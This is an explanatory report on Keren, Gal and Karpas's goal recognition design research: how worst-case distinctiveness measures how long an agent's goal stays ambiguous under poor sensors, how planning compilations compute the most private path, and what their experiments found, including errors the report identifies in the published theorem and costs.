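# Keren, Gal and Karpas on plans that keep an agent's goal private

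## How did research on recognising goals lead to a method for hiding them?

In *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments* (2016), Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas describe how an agent under observation can find out how long its goal can stay ambiguous. The agent, which may be a person, a robot or a program, is heading for one of several goals. The observer knows the possible goals and follows the agent's actions through sensors that miss some of them and confuse others. Given a description of the environment and the sensors, Keren, Gal and Karpas compute the largest number of steps the agent can take before its behaviour points to a single goal, and they find a path that can keep the goal ambiguous for that many steps.

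Keren, Gal and Karpas were motivated by everyday monitoring, such as surveillance and traffic cameras in cities, online shops that track purchases, and police who watch social media. They accept that this monitoring can prevent crimes and get shoppers better deals, but it also lets others track people and infer their goals. Real sensors have gaps in their coverage, which leave some room for privacy. For instance, if a walker turns off their phone's GPS, the observer gets only a rough position from the mobile network, and the walker's destination stays unclear for longer.

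Keren, Gal and Karpas all hold posts at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. Gal, a data scientist, and Karpas, who works on automated planning and robotics, supervised Keren's doctorate there, as the Technion reported in *Dr. Sarah Keren Joins CS* (2021). Keren now works on collaboration between robots and AI agents, including the automated design of environments that encourage it, according to the Technion's list of her projects.

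### Planning and goal recognition

The method rests on classical planning, a branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a known starting state to a goal. A state is a set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action a has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can perform it, and two lists of facts: those it adds, add(a), and those it deletes, del(a). Performing a in state s produces the state s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). Keren and Yeoh's conference tutorial *Goal Recognition Design* (2019) gives the example of movement on a grid. The action "move" requires the agent to be at one square and a second square to adjoin it. It adds the fact that the agent is at the second square and deletes the fact that the agent is at the first.

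In classical planning, every action has exactly one outcome, and the planner always knows the full state. Each action has a cost, and an optimal plan reaches the goal with the lowest total cost. If every action costs 1, the optimal plans are the shortest ones. States and actions form a graph, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm could in principle find an optimal plan, but the graph is usually far too large to search in full. Planning software therefore estimates the remaining cost from different states and uses these estimates to direct the search towards promising ones. If the estimates never exceed the true cost, a search that always extends the path with the lowest estimated total cost will still return an optimal plan.

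In goal recognition, an observer who knows the environment and the possible goals watches what an agent does and tries to infer its goal. Most goal recognition systems relied on a plan library, a stored description of the plans an agent might follow to each goal. In 2009 Ramirez and Geffner showed that planning software could recognise goals without one. A goal remains a candidate if some optimal plan for it agrees with the observations. When the observer sees every action, a goal passes this test if the cost of the steps taken so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from there, is no more than the cost of an optimal plan from the start.

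How hard it is to recognise an agent's goal depends on the agent's attitude to the observer. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) follow older work in distinguishing three settings. In keyhole recognition, the agent does not know or does not care about the observer. For example, a smart home system may try to detect in time that a resident is approaching a hot oven. In adversarial recognition, the agent tries to conceal its goal, and the usual example is an intruder in a computer network. In intended recognition, the agent helps the observer, as a robot might do so that a human teammate can see what it is about to fetch.

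### Designing an environment so that goals show early

Goal recognition takes the environment as given. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) asked how someone who controls the environment could change it, before any agent arrives, so that agents reveal their goals early. They introduced worst case distinctiveness (wcd) to measure how bad an environment is for recognition.

The definition is short when the observer sees every action. A path, meaning the opening part of a plan, is non-distinctive if it opens an optimal plan to one goal and also an optimal plan to a different goal. The wcd is the length of the longest non-distinctive path:

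wcd = max |π|, taken over all non-distinctive paths π.

Every opening part of a non-distinctive path is also non-distinctive. An optimal agent's goal is therefore ambiguous for an initial stretch, possibly of length zero, and with full observation it stays unambiguous after that. After more than wcd steps, the observer can be certain that at most one goal fits.

The standard illustration is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. Travellers move only forwards or sideways. Keren and Yeoh code such a room as a five-by-five grid, with the entrance in the middle of one side and the gates in the two far corners. The shortest route to either gate takes six steps, four forwards and two sideways. A shortest route never goes both left and right, so the first sideways step reveals the gate. A traveller can walk four steps straight ahead before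 taking that step, so the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is 4.

Suppose the airport puts a single barrier directly in front of the entrance. Everyone must then turn immediately, and the wcd falls from 4 to 0. The barrier blocks ten of the fifteen shortest routes to each gate, those that begin with a forward step, but the five that begin with a sideways step stay open, so nobody has to walk further. Keren and colleagues require that any change leave the optimal cost of every goal the same. Among the changes that reduce wcd the most, they look for the smallest, so they prefer one barrier to several with the same effect.

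### Dropping the assumptions

The 2014 paper assumed that agents act optimally, that the outcomes of actions are certain, and that both the agent and the observer see everything. Keren, Gal and Karpas presented these assumptions as a first stage, and over the next two years they relaxed them to allow for agents that don't always act optimally and observers that don't see everything.

The first assumption Keren, Gal and Karpas dropped was that agents act optimally. Their 2015 paper, *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, gave agents a budget b for detours. An agent with goal g may follow any plan that costs at most C*(g) + b, where C*(g) is the cost of an optimal plan. Plans within this limit are called legal. In the airport design, a budget of two steps is enough to make the barrier ineffective. A traveller can step right, walk four squares forwards and step back left, which leads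 round the barrier to the middle of the far wall. That takes six steps, and each gate is two steps further on, so the whole route stays within the limit of eight. The wcd is now 6 with or without the barrier, and in their 2019 article Keren and colleagues needed three barriers to bring it back to 0.

Some agents stray from the best route because they do not know the place well. Others do it on purpose, which the 2015 paper models separately as "bounded deception". In this model, agents heading to the one sensitive goal follow an optimal path to some other goal for as long as their budget allows, while all other agents act optimally. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2020) point out in *Goal Recognition Design*, a survey of the field, that a budget of four steps allows a traveller in the airport to walk all the way to the wrong gate before turning back. Hiding thus entered this line of research as a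 threat, and the researchers calculated how far a deceiver could get so that a designer could close off the routes that made it possible.

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016), in *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions*, published early that year, turned to the observer's eyesight. They divided actions into those that the observer sees and those that it does not, and assumed that the observer cannot tell an unseen action from no action at all. Their example has one truck, three locations and three parcels:

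- Parcels 1 and 2 start with the truck at location 1, and parcel 3 starts at location 2.
- Under the first goal, parcel 1 must go to location 2, and parcels 2 and 3 to location 3.
- Under the second goal, parcel 1 must go to location 3, and parcel 3 to location 1.

If the observer sees every action, the wcd is 1, because both goals require loading parcel 1 and the next action reveals which goal the agent has. If the observer cannot see any loading or unloading, it sees only the truck's journeys, and for both goals the truck drives from location 1 to 2 and then to 3. An agent with the first goal can then complete its plan of eight actions without revealing its goal, so the wcd rises to 8. An agent with the second goal can take only five actions before it must drive back to location 1, which reveals its goal. Adding a single sensor that detects the loading of parcel 2 returns the wcd to 1.

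With full observation, a goal stays ambiguous only while the agent's actions could lead to another goal. In the truck example, the agent may already have done something that makes sense for only one goal, such as loading parcel 2, and still keep its goal ambiguous because nobody saw it. The length of time a goal can stay hidden also depends on the goal. The two airport travellers share a corridor for the same four steps, but one truck driver can hide for eight actions and the other for five. An agent who wants privacy therefore needs a figure for its own goal, since the overall wcd may be too optimistic.

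The 2016 IJCAI paper generalised the model of the observer again. An action may now produce any one of several signals, or none, and different actions may produce the same signal, so the model covers noise and coarse sensors as well as blind spots. Keren, Gal and Karpas kept the assumption that actions have deterministic outcomes, which Wayllace and colleagues relaxed separately. The assumption that agents act optimally has been harder to relax. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) still lists it as one of the field's two main limitations, because work on suboptimal agents mostly allows only limited deviations from the best plan. The other is the computing time needed to recalculate the wcd for every candidate change to an environment.

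### Changing sides

By 2016 Keren, Gal and Karpas could calculate the largest number of steps an agent could take while its goal stayed unclear, and could produce a path that achieved this maximum. A security officer would see that figure as a weakness in the building, but a traveller who wants to keep a destination private can read it as the most privacy the building allows, and follow the path. In the small airport, someone who picked one of the fifteen shortest routes to a gate at random would keep the gate ambiguous for 1.3 steps on average. The best of these equally short routes would keep it ambiguous for four.

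In one section of the IJCAI paper, Keren and colleagues take the agent's side and suggest three uses of the existing tools. An agent can calculate the wcd for its true goal, follow the path that the calculation returns, and compare two sensor models to decide whether extra privacy is worth the lost function. For example, turning off a phone's GPS may raise the wcd, but the navigation app may lose track of the user's location. In their slides for a security seminar in November 2016, Keren and colleagues called this "cloaking" and said that the path "potentially" maximises privacy for "at most" wcd steps. Those qualifiers are needed because wcd is a worst case for the observer, and with noisy sensors it assumes that the signals happen to favour the agent.

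The rest of the paper concerns recognition, and the measure is still used to assess how well an observer can recognise goals. In their earlier papers, Keren, Gal and Karpas searched for the set of barriers or sensors that reduces wcd the most. The equivalent tool for privacy would search for the changes that raise wcd the most, within some limit on cost or inconvenience, but the IJCAI paper has no such algorithm. Its agent can compare sensor models it already has, and the authors left the wider range of possible sensor changes to future work.

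Keren and colleagues' later accounts of the IJCAI paper are mixed on its connection to privacy. Their 2019 journal article, which extends five of their conference papers, returns to the keyhole setting, where the observer does not affect the agent's behaviour. There they say the IJCAI paper added noisy sensors and introduced a new way for designers to improve recognition, by refining the observer's sensors. That description does not mention privacy. In their 2020 survey, they say that agents who want privacy can use the same measure and tools, and in a table of about fourteen models, only the IJCAI paper has "privacy preserving" as its type of agent. However, the table still lists sensor refinement as the paper's design change, which works against such an agent.

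The title of the IJCAI paper could also lead readers to confuse its subject with privacy-preserving multi-agent planning, on which Brafman and others were publishing at about the same time. That research concerns several agents who must produce a plan together without showing one another everything. Two haulage firms, for example, might arrange a joint delivery without revealing their depots or spare capacity. Each would share only what the other needs for coordination and withhold the full model of its own actions and local state. Those agents risk revealing private information to their partners while they plan, whereas the agent that Keren and colleagues describe plans alone and may reveal its goal through its actions. The observer already knows which actions are available, which goals are possible and which plans the agent might follow to each, so the only secret is which goal the agent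 has chosen.

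## How is privacy measured when the observer's sensors are poor?

An observer with perfect sensors knows every step the agent has taken and only has to work out which goals those steps could lead to. If the sensors are poor, the observer must also work out which steps the agent may have taken. Keren, Gal and Karpas therefore first described what the observer detects when the agent takes each action, then redefined worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) in those terms.

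### What the observer receives

In their 2016 paper, Keren and colleagues give every action a set of observation tokens, the signals that the observer may receive when the agent performs that action. If A is the set of actions and O the set of tokens, the sensor model is a function

S : A → 2^O \ ∅

which assigns each action a a non-empty set of tokens, S(a). Every time the agent performs a, the sensors produce one token from S(a). With full observation, each action has a single token that no other action shares. With a coarse sensor, several actions have the same token. With a noisy sensor, one action has several possible tokens, as when a camera sometimes mistakes a step straight ahead for a step to the right.

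The empty token, o∅, means that the observer receives nothing, and the observer's record shows no gap where the action occurred, as with the unseen loading in the truck example. If a sensor instead registers every action but cannot tell one from another, the observer can still count the actions. In their 2019 article, Keren and colleagues describe a robot that moves blocks out of sight of an observer who can hear each movement. The shorter of the two possible plans takes three actions, so a fourth would reveal the goal, and the wcd is 3. If the robot were silent, the observer could not count its movements, and the robot could complete either plan without revealing its goal.

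Since an action may have several tokens, a path may produce several different observations. The set of all of them is op(π), the observable projections of the path π:

- op(⟨⟩) = {⟨⟩}
- op(⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩) = S(a₁) × op(⟨a₂, …, aₙ⟩), if o∅ is not in S(a₁)
- op(⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩) = [(S(a₁) \ {o∅}) × op(⟨a₂, …, aₙ⟩)] ∪ op(⟨a₂, …, aₙ⟩), if o∅ is in S(a₁)

The observer may receive any token of the first action followed by any observation that the remaining actions can produce. If the first action can go unseen, the observer may also receive only the observations of the remaining actions. For example, if the first of two actions emits x or nothing and the second emits y or z, the observer may receive xy, xz, y or z.

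### From observations to a number of steps

A path fits a goal if it is the opening part of a legal plan for that goal. An observation o fits a goal if at least one legal path to that goal may produce it, and Gᴼ(o) is the set of goals that o fits. A path π is non-distinctive if it fits at least one goal and

max |Gᴼ(o)| > 1, taken over all o in op(π).

This means that at least one observation the path may produce also fits a second goal.

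The wcd is still the length of the longest non-distinctive path. For an agent with goal g, the relevant figure covers only the non-distinctive paths that open a legal plan to g:

wcd-g = max |π|, taken over all non-distinctive paths π that fit g.

The overall wcd is the largest of these figures.

The observer can use wcd even without knowing how many steps the agent has taken. Every token comes from some action, so the number of tokens received is a lower limit on the number of steps. In 2019 Keren and colleagues proved that once this limit exceeds wcd, only one goal fits the observations. If actions have different costs, the observer calculates the limit by adding up the lowest cost of any action that could explain each token.

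### One grid with four kinds of sensor

Keren and colleagues illustrate these definitions with the airport grid, where the shortest route to either gate takes six steps. They compare four sensor models and follow a traveller who steps right from the entrance and then forwards, which makes sense only for someone going to the right-hand gate.

| Sensors | What the observer receives from the two moves | Gates that fit | wcd of the grid |
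|---|---|---|---|
| Full observation | Both moves | Right | 4 |
| Some sensors missing | The second move only | Right | 5 |
| Coarse: one token per zone | "Zone C" | Both | 5 |
| Noisy: neighbouring zones confused | "Zone C" or "Zone D" | Both, or right only | 5 |

The coarse and noisy models also have the blind spots of the model with missing sensors, and one of these explains the rise from 4 to 5. A traveller bound for the right-hand gate can walk four steps straight ahead to the far wall, then turn right onto a square that has no sensor. The observer does not detect the turn until the sixth step, which reaches the gate. There is no such square on the way to the left-hand gate, so the first step to the left reveals the goal. In the noisy model, wcd-g is 5 for the right-hand gate and 4 for the left-hand one. The overall wcd of 5 therefore overstates the privacy of a traveller bound for the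 left-hand gate by one step.

In the table, the wcd is 5 both when some sensors are missing and when the sensors are coarse, because it depends only on the longest ambiguous path. Privacy can still differ on other routes. For example, someone who turns right at the entrance reveals the goal by the second step if some sensors are missing, but not if the sensors are coarse.

All these figures assume that travellers take a shortest route. The 2019 article makes two conflicting statements about travellers who have a budget for detours. Its introduction gives the fully observed grid a wcd of 6 for a budget of two steps, but Keren and colleagues later write that a budget of at least four steps raises the wcd by two in each of the four models. A short calculation supports the first statement. The gates are four steps apart, so at least one is always two or more steps from the traveller. With a budget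 of b, the whole route may take 6 + b steps, so the traveller can keep both gates possible for at most 4 + b steps. For any even b, a traveller can reach this limit by arriving at the middle of the far wall after exactly 4 + b steps. A budget of two therefore gives a wcd of 6, and a budget of four gives 8.

### The observer's worst case is the agent's best case

A path counts as non-distinctive if at least one of its possible observations fits a second goal. In the noisy grid, the step right and the step forwards may produce "Zone C", which fits both gates, or "Zone D", which fits only the right-hand gate. The path is non-distinctive even when the observer receives "Zone D", because it could have produced "Zone C".

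This rule suits an observer who wants a guarantee. After more than wcd steps, every observation the sensors could produce fits only one goal, however badly the sensors perform. The agent has no matching guarantee that its goal stays private before then. Keren and colleagues state that the measure accounts for every possible token, however unlikely, and their sensor model contains no probabilities.

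The worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) can be much larger than the average number of steps for which a goal stays hidden. In an invented example, each of four steps independently has an even chance of emitting a token that reveals the goal, and a fifth step always reveals it. The wcd is 4, but the chance that the goal stays hidden through all four steps is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, and on average it stays hidden for slightly less than one step. If each of the four steps had only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the goal, it would stay hidden through all four about 66% of the time, and the wcd would still be 4.

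Some long paths stay private whatever the sensors report. In the noisy grid, a traveller who walks straight to the far wall and then turns right keeps the goal private for all five steps. Travellers to both gates may take the first four steps, so any tokens they produce fit both gates, and the fifth step never produces a token. An agent who wanted this guarantee could replace the maximum in the definition of a non-distinctive path with a minimum, and so count only paths whose every possible observation fits another goal. By that standard, the straight route still offers five steps of privacy, but turning right at the entrance offers only one. Keren and colleagues do not calculate this stricter figure, and wcd alone does not show whether the longest path stays private under every possible observation or only under some.

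Another approach is to use averages. In 2020, Wayllace, Keren and colleagues, in *Accounting for Observer’s Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design*, studied agents whose actions may have accidental outcomes. Their observer sees no actions, only signals from the agent's current state, and some states give the same signal. An agent follows a policy, a rule that says what to do in each state, and chance determines which sequence of states and actions, or trajectory, results. For each trajectory τ, DC(τ) is the cost of the longest opening stretch during which the observations fit more than one goal. The expected distinctiveness of a policy π weights these costs by their probabilities:

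ED(π) = Σ P(τ) · DC(τ), summed over all trajectories τ.

The expected wcd is the highest such average that any legal policy achieves. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* (Wayllace, 2021) explains that a plain worst case would be unsuitable because it could be infinite if an agent kept slipping back to an earlier state.

In an example from Wayllace and colleagues, the agent reaches its goal through one of two places that the observer cannot tell apart. On the way to one of the goals, the first move has a 20% chance of ending in the wrong place, which takes an extra move to correct. The last move reveals the goal. The expected wcd is 1 + 0.2 + 1 = 2.2. If each place has its own signal, the observer can infer the goal from the correction, so the expected wcd falls to 2.0. Both figures include the move that reveals the goal, although the definition of DC excludes it. Wayllace also excludes it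 and gets 1.2 for the original example.

These averages use the probabilities of where the agent ends up. They do not account for noisy sensors, because each state in this model always gives the same signal. If the sensors were noisy, the agent would have to average over the possible signals and would need to know how likely each one is.

### Better and worse sensors

An agent can sometimes influence how well others observe it. For example, a walker can turn off a phone's GPS, though this makes navigation worse. Keren and colleagues use a small grid with two destinations to show how this increases privacy. If the GPS is on, the first step to the left reveals which destination the walker has chosen, but if it is off, the destination is still ambiguous after that step and the next two.

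Keren and colleagues call the sharper sensor model a refinement of the other. To define this, let A_S[a] be the set of actions that share at least one token with action a under sensor model S. A second model S′ refines S if two conditions hold for every action a:

1. If a can go unseen under S′, it can also go unseen under S.
2. A_S′[a] ⊆ A_S[a], so any two actions that the observer may confuse under S′ are also open to confusion under S.

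According to a corollary in the 2016 paper, refining a sensor model cannot raise wcd. Full observation refines every other model, so wcd is at least as high with poor sensors as with full observation. But making sensors worse does not always raise it. In the airport grid, where some sensors are already missing, replacing exact positions with zones leaves wcd at 5. Similarly, a phone user could accept worse navigation and gain no privacy by this measure.

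### Testing the theorem about refinement

Keren and colleagues derive the corollary from their stronger Theorem 2. For any legal path, they take the observation that fits the most goals and count those goals. According to the theorem, refinement cannot raise this count, but a small counterexample worked out for this report shows that refinement can raise it.

Suppose three actions, a, b and c, each lead in one step to a different goal. Under the old sensors, a emits x or z, b emits x or y, and c emits y or z. Under the new sensors, all three emit w. The new model counts as a refinement because, in both models, each action shares a token with both of the others and none can go unseen. Yet the observer learns less from the refined sensors, since each old token fits exactly two goals (x, for example, rules out c's goal), while w fits all three.

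The definition allows this because it compares actions only in pairs. It prevents new pairs of actions from becoming confusable, but three actions that were confusable two at a time may become confusable all at once. The published proof assumes that the count can rise only by adding a goal that previously shared no observation with the agent's own. The counterexample has no such goal, because action a already shared one token with b and a different token with c.

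The corollary about wcd still holds, because a path is non-distinctive if it can produce the same observation as a path to even one other goal. Suppose a path π to goal g and a path π′ to another goal can produce the same observation under the new sensors. Each token in that observation comes from one action in π and one in π′. By the second condition, those two actions also share a token under the old sensors. If they share only the empty token, both drop out of the observation. All other actions went unseen, and by the first condition they could also have gone unseen before. The two paths could therefore have produced a common observation under the old sensors too. So every path that is non-distinctive after refinement was non-distinctive before it, and wcd cannot rise. The argument also holds for wcd-g, the value that matters to an agent with a particular goal.

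The theorem holds if each action emits the same token every time. Then if a shares a token with b and b shares one with c, all three have the same token, so checking pairs is enough. The theorem fails only for noisy sensors, which the 2016 paper added to the model. Wayllace avoids this problem by studying states that each have one fixed signal, and she proves that refining a state cannot raise the expected distinctiveness of any policy.

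In 2019 Keren and colleagues narrowed the definition to changes that single out one action at a time and give it its own token. This excludes the three-action counterexample, in which the new sensors single out no action. Keren and colleagues state the same inequality about the number of goals, with essentially the same proof, and draw the same conclusion about non-distinctive paths. However, the formal condition still concerns only pairs. If we add a fourth action that has its own token throughout, the change to a, b and c meets the condition, and the count again rises from 2 to 3. The inequality does hold if the other actions keep their old tokens, which is how they describe the change in words.

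## How is the most private plan found, and what did the experiments show?

As a baseline, Keren and colleagues find the most private path by exhaustive search. The search starts from the empty path and adds one action at a time. It drops any path that cannot begin a legal plan. It also drops any path for which every possible observation fits only one goal, since no later action can make the goal ambiguous again. The longest remaining path gives the wcd.

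This search is slow because it has to treat two routes to the same place as separate paths. If b actions are available at each step, there may be bⁿ paths of n steps. Each path also needs its own goal recognition test, which Keren and colleagues ran in 2014 by solving a new planning problem for every goal that was still possible. With noisy sensors, the number of observation sequences to test can grow exponentially with the length of the path. If each action can emit either of two tokens, a path of 20 steps can produce 2²⁰ sequences, or about a million, and the search must test all of them before it can drop the path.

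Keren, Gal and Karpas therefore turned to compilation, which rewrites a problem as a standard planning problem that existing software can solve. Unlike the exhaustive search, which works for any set of legal plans, their compilation requires legal plans to be optimal or to cost at most a fixed amount more than the optimum.

### Two imaginary agents

The first compilation, which Keren and colleagues called latest-split, assumes full observation. Two imaginary agents start in the same place and head for different goals. They can move together until they split up, then each moves alone. A joint move costs slightly less than two separate moves, so the lowest-cost solution keeps the agents together for as long as their optimal plans allow. The number of joint moves in that solution is the wcd. In the planner code from their 2019 tutorial, Keren and colleagues set the cost of a separate move at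 10,000 and a joint move at 19,980, so moving together saves only 0.2% of the cost of one separate move.

With poor sensors, two agents can take different actions and still produce the same observation. The 2016 IJCAI paper's compilation, common-declare, therefore separates what an agent does from what the observer receives. Keren and colleagues build it as follows:

1. They make two copies of every fact, one for each imaginary agent. Both agents start in the same state, the first with goal g₀ and the second with goal g₁. A solution must bring both agents to their goals.
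2. They give each agent a separate copy of every action for each token it may emit. If a step forwards can register as "Zone C" or "Zone D", the planning software can use either a "Zone C" step or a "Zone D" step.
3. After each action, the agent must declare its token before it can act again. If both agents have the same token waiting, they can declare it jointly. An agent whose action went unseen can declare the empty token alone.
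4. A flag called "not-exposed" is true at the start, and joint declarations are possible only while it stays true. The first time either agent has to declare a visible token alone, the flag becomes false for good.

While the flag is true, the tokens declared so far fit both goals, so goal g₀ can stay ambiguous for as many steps as the first agent takes before exposure. When g₁ is the only alternative, wcd-g for g₀ is the largest possible number of these steps, and Keren, Gal and Karpas use the costs to make the software find it.

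The costs are easiest to follow in the 2019 version. If every action costs 1, Keren and colleagues charge the first agent 1 − ε for each step before exposure and 1 for each step afterwards. The second agent always pays full price, since otherwise the software might maximise the wrong agent's unseen steps. If π₀ and π₁ are the two agents' plans and u is the number of steps the first agent takes before exposure, the total cost is

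|π₀| + |π₁| − εu.

Keren and colleagues set ε below 1/C*(g₀), where C*(g₀) is the length of an optimal plan for the first agent. The discounts on an optimal plan then total less than one step. This is meant to ensure that neither agent can gain by making a detour, so that the software maximises u only among pairs of optimal plans. Strictly, ε should be below 1/(C*(g₀) + 1), because the extra step in a detour could also be discounted. The tutorial's discount is small enough to meet this condition for plans of several hundred steps.

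When agents may take limited detours, the 2019 version gives each agent a timer that must end exactly at that agent's cost limit. An agent that arrives early fills the remaining time with idle steps, which count as exposure and so cannot inflate the wcd. Most planning software handles numbers poorly, so Keren and colleagues represent each time step as a separate fact, which makes the problem larger.

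### A run on the noisy grid

Keren and colleagues trace the method on the noisy airport grid from the previous section. The first agent is bound for the left-hand gate and the second for the right-hand one. Both walk four steps straight ahead. At each step the software gives them the same token, such as "Zone C" for the first step, and they declare it jointly. At the far wall the first agent turns left and emits "Zone E". The second agent cannot produce that token without leaving its optimal route, so the first must declare it alone, after four steps in which the goal stayed ambiguous.

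If the agents swap roles, the one heading for the right-hand gate takes the same four steps and then turns right onto the square without a sensor. There it declares the empty token and keeps its discount. It has to declare a token alone only at the sixth step, when it reaches the gate, so the result is 5. With ε = 0.1, the solutions cost 12 − 0.4 = 11.6 for the left-hand gate and 12 − 0.5 = 11.5 for the right-hand one.

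The solution also contains the path itself, which the real agent can follow. Several paths may tie for the longest, and the software returns only one of them. Keren and colleagues show that this choice does not affect how many steps an optimal agent has left after the first wcd-g steps, because all its plans have the same length. With a detour budget of b, the number of steps left can differ by up to b. Tied paths may still differ in how likely they are to stay private.

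### Why the method takes goals in pairs

Each run compares two goals, which is enough to find the wcd for any number of goals. If a path can produce an observation that also fits a second goal, every earlier part of that observation fits that goal too. A single alternative goal can therefore explain the whole ambiguous part of the path.

The order of the pair matters when sensors are poor, as the results of 4 and 5 on the noisy grid show. The observer's overall wcd is the maximum over all ordered pairs, so finding it for n goals means solving n(n − 1) planning problems. An agent who knows its own goal needs to solve only the n − 1 problems in which the first imaginary agent has that goal, which for ten goals is 9 problems instead of 90.

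Keren, Gal and Karpas could have put all n goals into one problem, with an imaginary agent for each goal. But any group of agents might then act together, so Keren and colleagues calculated that each action could need up to 2ⁿ − 1 versions. For ten goals, that is up to 1,023.

### An error in the 2016 costs

The costs printed in the IJCAI paper differ from the 2019 costs. There, Keren and colleagues charge 1 for every real action and add a small charge when the first agent declares a token:

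- ε if it declares the token alone
- ε/2 if both agents declare the token jointly
- nothing if the action went unseen and the flag is still true.

Compared with a separate declaration, an unseen step therefore saves ε, but a shared token saves only ε/2. This can make the software return the wrong path. In an example constructed for this report, the first agent has two optimal plans of six steps. One opens with three unseen steps, and the fourth reveals the goal. The other opens with five steps whose tokens the second agent can match, and the sixth reveals the goal. The first plan saves 3ε and the second only 2.5ε, so the software returns the first plan and a value of 3, although the correct value is 5.

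The published proof assumes that the only way to lower the total cost is to take more steps before the first separate declaration. In the example, that is false because three unseen steps reduce the cost more than five shared ones. The path the software returns still stays ambiguous for as long as reported, so the error can only make the result too low. It can lower the result by at most half, since no step before exposure reduces the cost more than twice as much as another. An agent who relied on the result would miss a more private path. The error is more serious for an observer, because the goal could still be ambiguous after the point where recognition was supposedly guaranteed.

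The error can occur only when there is a choice between unseen steps and shared tokens, so it cannot occur with full observation. It was also absent from latest-expose, the compilation that Keren and colleagues published earlier in 2016 for sensors that either identify an action exactly or miss it. Latest-expose gives shared and unseen steps the same discount, as does the 2019 version of common-declare. With equal discounts, the totals for the two plans in the example would be 3ε and 5ε, and the software would return the correct path.

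The 2019 definition has a different flaw as printed. Only the first agent can declare an unseen step without changing the flag. Suppose the first agent's opening step emits x, while the second agent takes an unseen step and then emits x. The observer receives x in both cases, so the first agent's step is ambiguous. But the printed rules count the second agent's unseen step as exposure, so the result is 0 instead of 1. Restoring the 2016 rule, which lets both agents declare unseen steps without changing the flag, would fix this.

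### The 2016 experiment

Keren and colleagues tested common-declare on 66 problems from three standard planning domains. There were 20 logistics problems, in which vehicles deliver packages, 12 blocks-world problems, in which an agent stacks blocks in a required order, and 34 walks on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. They made the sensor models by hand:

- In the models with unseen actions, the observer missed loading and unloading in logistics, picking up and putting down in blocks world, and a random 10% of moves on the grid.
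- The coarse models kept these blind spots. In logistics and blocks world, one coarse model showed only which object an action affected, and another showed only the type of action, so that all truck journeys looked alike. On the grid, four neighbouring squares shared a token.
- In the noisy models for logistics and blocks world, a visible action could emit either its object or its type. On the grid, a move could register as a move to an adjacent square.

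Keren, Gal and Karpas solved the compiled problems with the planning system Fast Downward, using the search algorithm A* and an estimate called LM-cut. The method requires optimal plans, which this combination returns. Each run was limited to 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory. The table gives the average wcd and, in brackets, the share of problems solved with common-declare.

| Sensors | Logistics | Blocks world | Grid |
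|---|---|---|---|
| Full observation | 1 (80%) | 5.3 (100%) | 2.8 (100%) |
| Some actions unseen | 1.2 (90%) | 6.1 (100%) | 3.02 (100%) |
| Coarse: object or area only | 1.2 (90%) | 6.1 (100%) | 3.09 (100%) |
| Coarse: type of action only | 13 (85%) | 8.5 (100%) | – |
| Noisy | 13 (70%) | 8.5 (75%) | 3.18 (100%) |

Poorer sensors raised the average wcd in all three domains, but by very different amounts. In logistics, almost all of the increase came from hiding which vehicle or package an action involved. Adding noise to that coarse model did not change the average in logistics or blocks world. On the grid, going from full observation to noisy sensors added less than half a step.

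The software solved fewer problems with noisy sensors, so the averages may cover different sets of problems. An earlier experiment by Keren and colleagues shows that this can affect the results. On fully observed logistics problems, latest-split solved 90% with an average wcd of 3.51, while latest-expose solved 60% with an average of 3.71. Both methods calculate the same quantity when every action is visible, so the averages probably differ because the methods solved different problems. If the code used the printed costs, the cost error could also have lowered some of the IJCAI paper's averages for poor sensors.

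The experiment shows that the software can calculate wcd for problems of this size. It does not show how long a goal would stay private in practice, because Keren, Gal and Karpas did not have an agent follow the paths while a person or a recognition system tried to guess its goal.

### The price of a general method

Common-declare handles every sensor model in the framework, but it is slower than methods made for simpler sensors. On fully observed logistics problems, Keren and colleagues report average times of 2.85 seconds for latest-split, 35.1 for latest-expose and 263.8 for common-declare. Common-declare took about 93 times as long as latest-split, the most specialised method, on these problems, about 17 times as long in blocks world and about twice as long on the grid. The specialised methods are faster because they combine an action and its token in a single step, which leaves fewer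 options to search.

Noisy sensors made common-declare slowest, because each extra token adds another copy of an action. Average times were 397.3 seconds in logistics, 373.5 in blocks world and 1.33 on the grid. These are 1.5, 3.3 and 2.1 times as long as with the next slowest sensor model in each domain. The paper describes the increase as 50% to 330% more time, but 3.3 times as long is 230% more, not 330%.

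In 2019 Keren and colleagues ran a larger evaluation with 3,732 problems from eight domains, including intrusion detection and an astronaut's maintenance tasks on a space station. They generated the sensor models at random and made some problems smaller so that the software could handle them. With full observation, common-declare now took between 1.4 and 4 times as long as latest-split.

The grid results are the clearest because the software solved every grid problem. The average wcd for optimal agents was 10.1 with full observation, 13.9 with unseen actions, 14.9 with coarse sensors and 15.9 with noisy ones. A detour budget of two steps raised the average to 12.1 with full observation and 18.0 with noisy sensors. A budget of one step gave the same results as no budget, and three steps the same as two, because a detour on a grid always takes an even number of extra steps.

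Results for the other domains are much less complete. Keren, Gal and Karpas write that common-declare solved all instances, but their table of results contradicts this. With noisy sensors and optimal agents, the share solved was between 10% and 30% in the seven other domains. When agents were also allowed limited detours, the software solved none of the noisy problems outside the grid. This seriously limits its use for privacy, because real sensors are often noisy and someone who wants to hide a destination may well accept a longer route.

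The 2019 evaluation also measured how much privacy an agent could lose if the observer changed the environment to make goals easier to recognize. Keren and colleagues allowed up to four changes, such as adding a sensor, making one more precise or blocking an action. With noisy sensors, these changes lowered the wcd in 85% of blocks-world problems and 43% of grid problems, with average reductions of 1.81 and 4.1. An agent that calculated its path before such changes may therefore reveal its goal earlier than it expects.

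## When should an agent's goal be visible, and when hidden?

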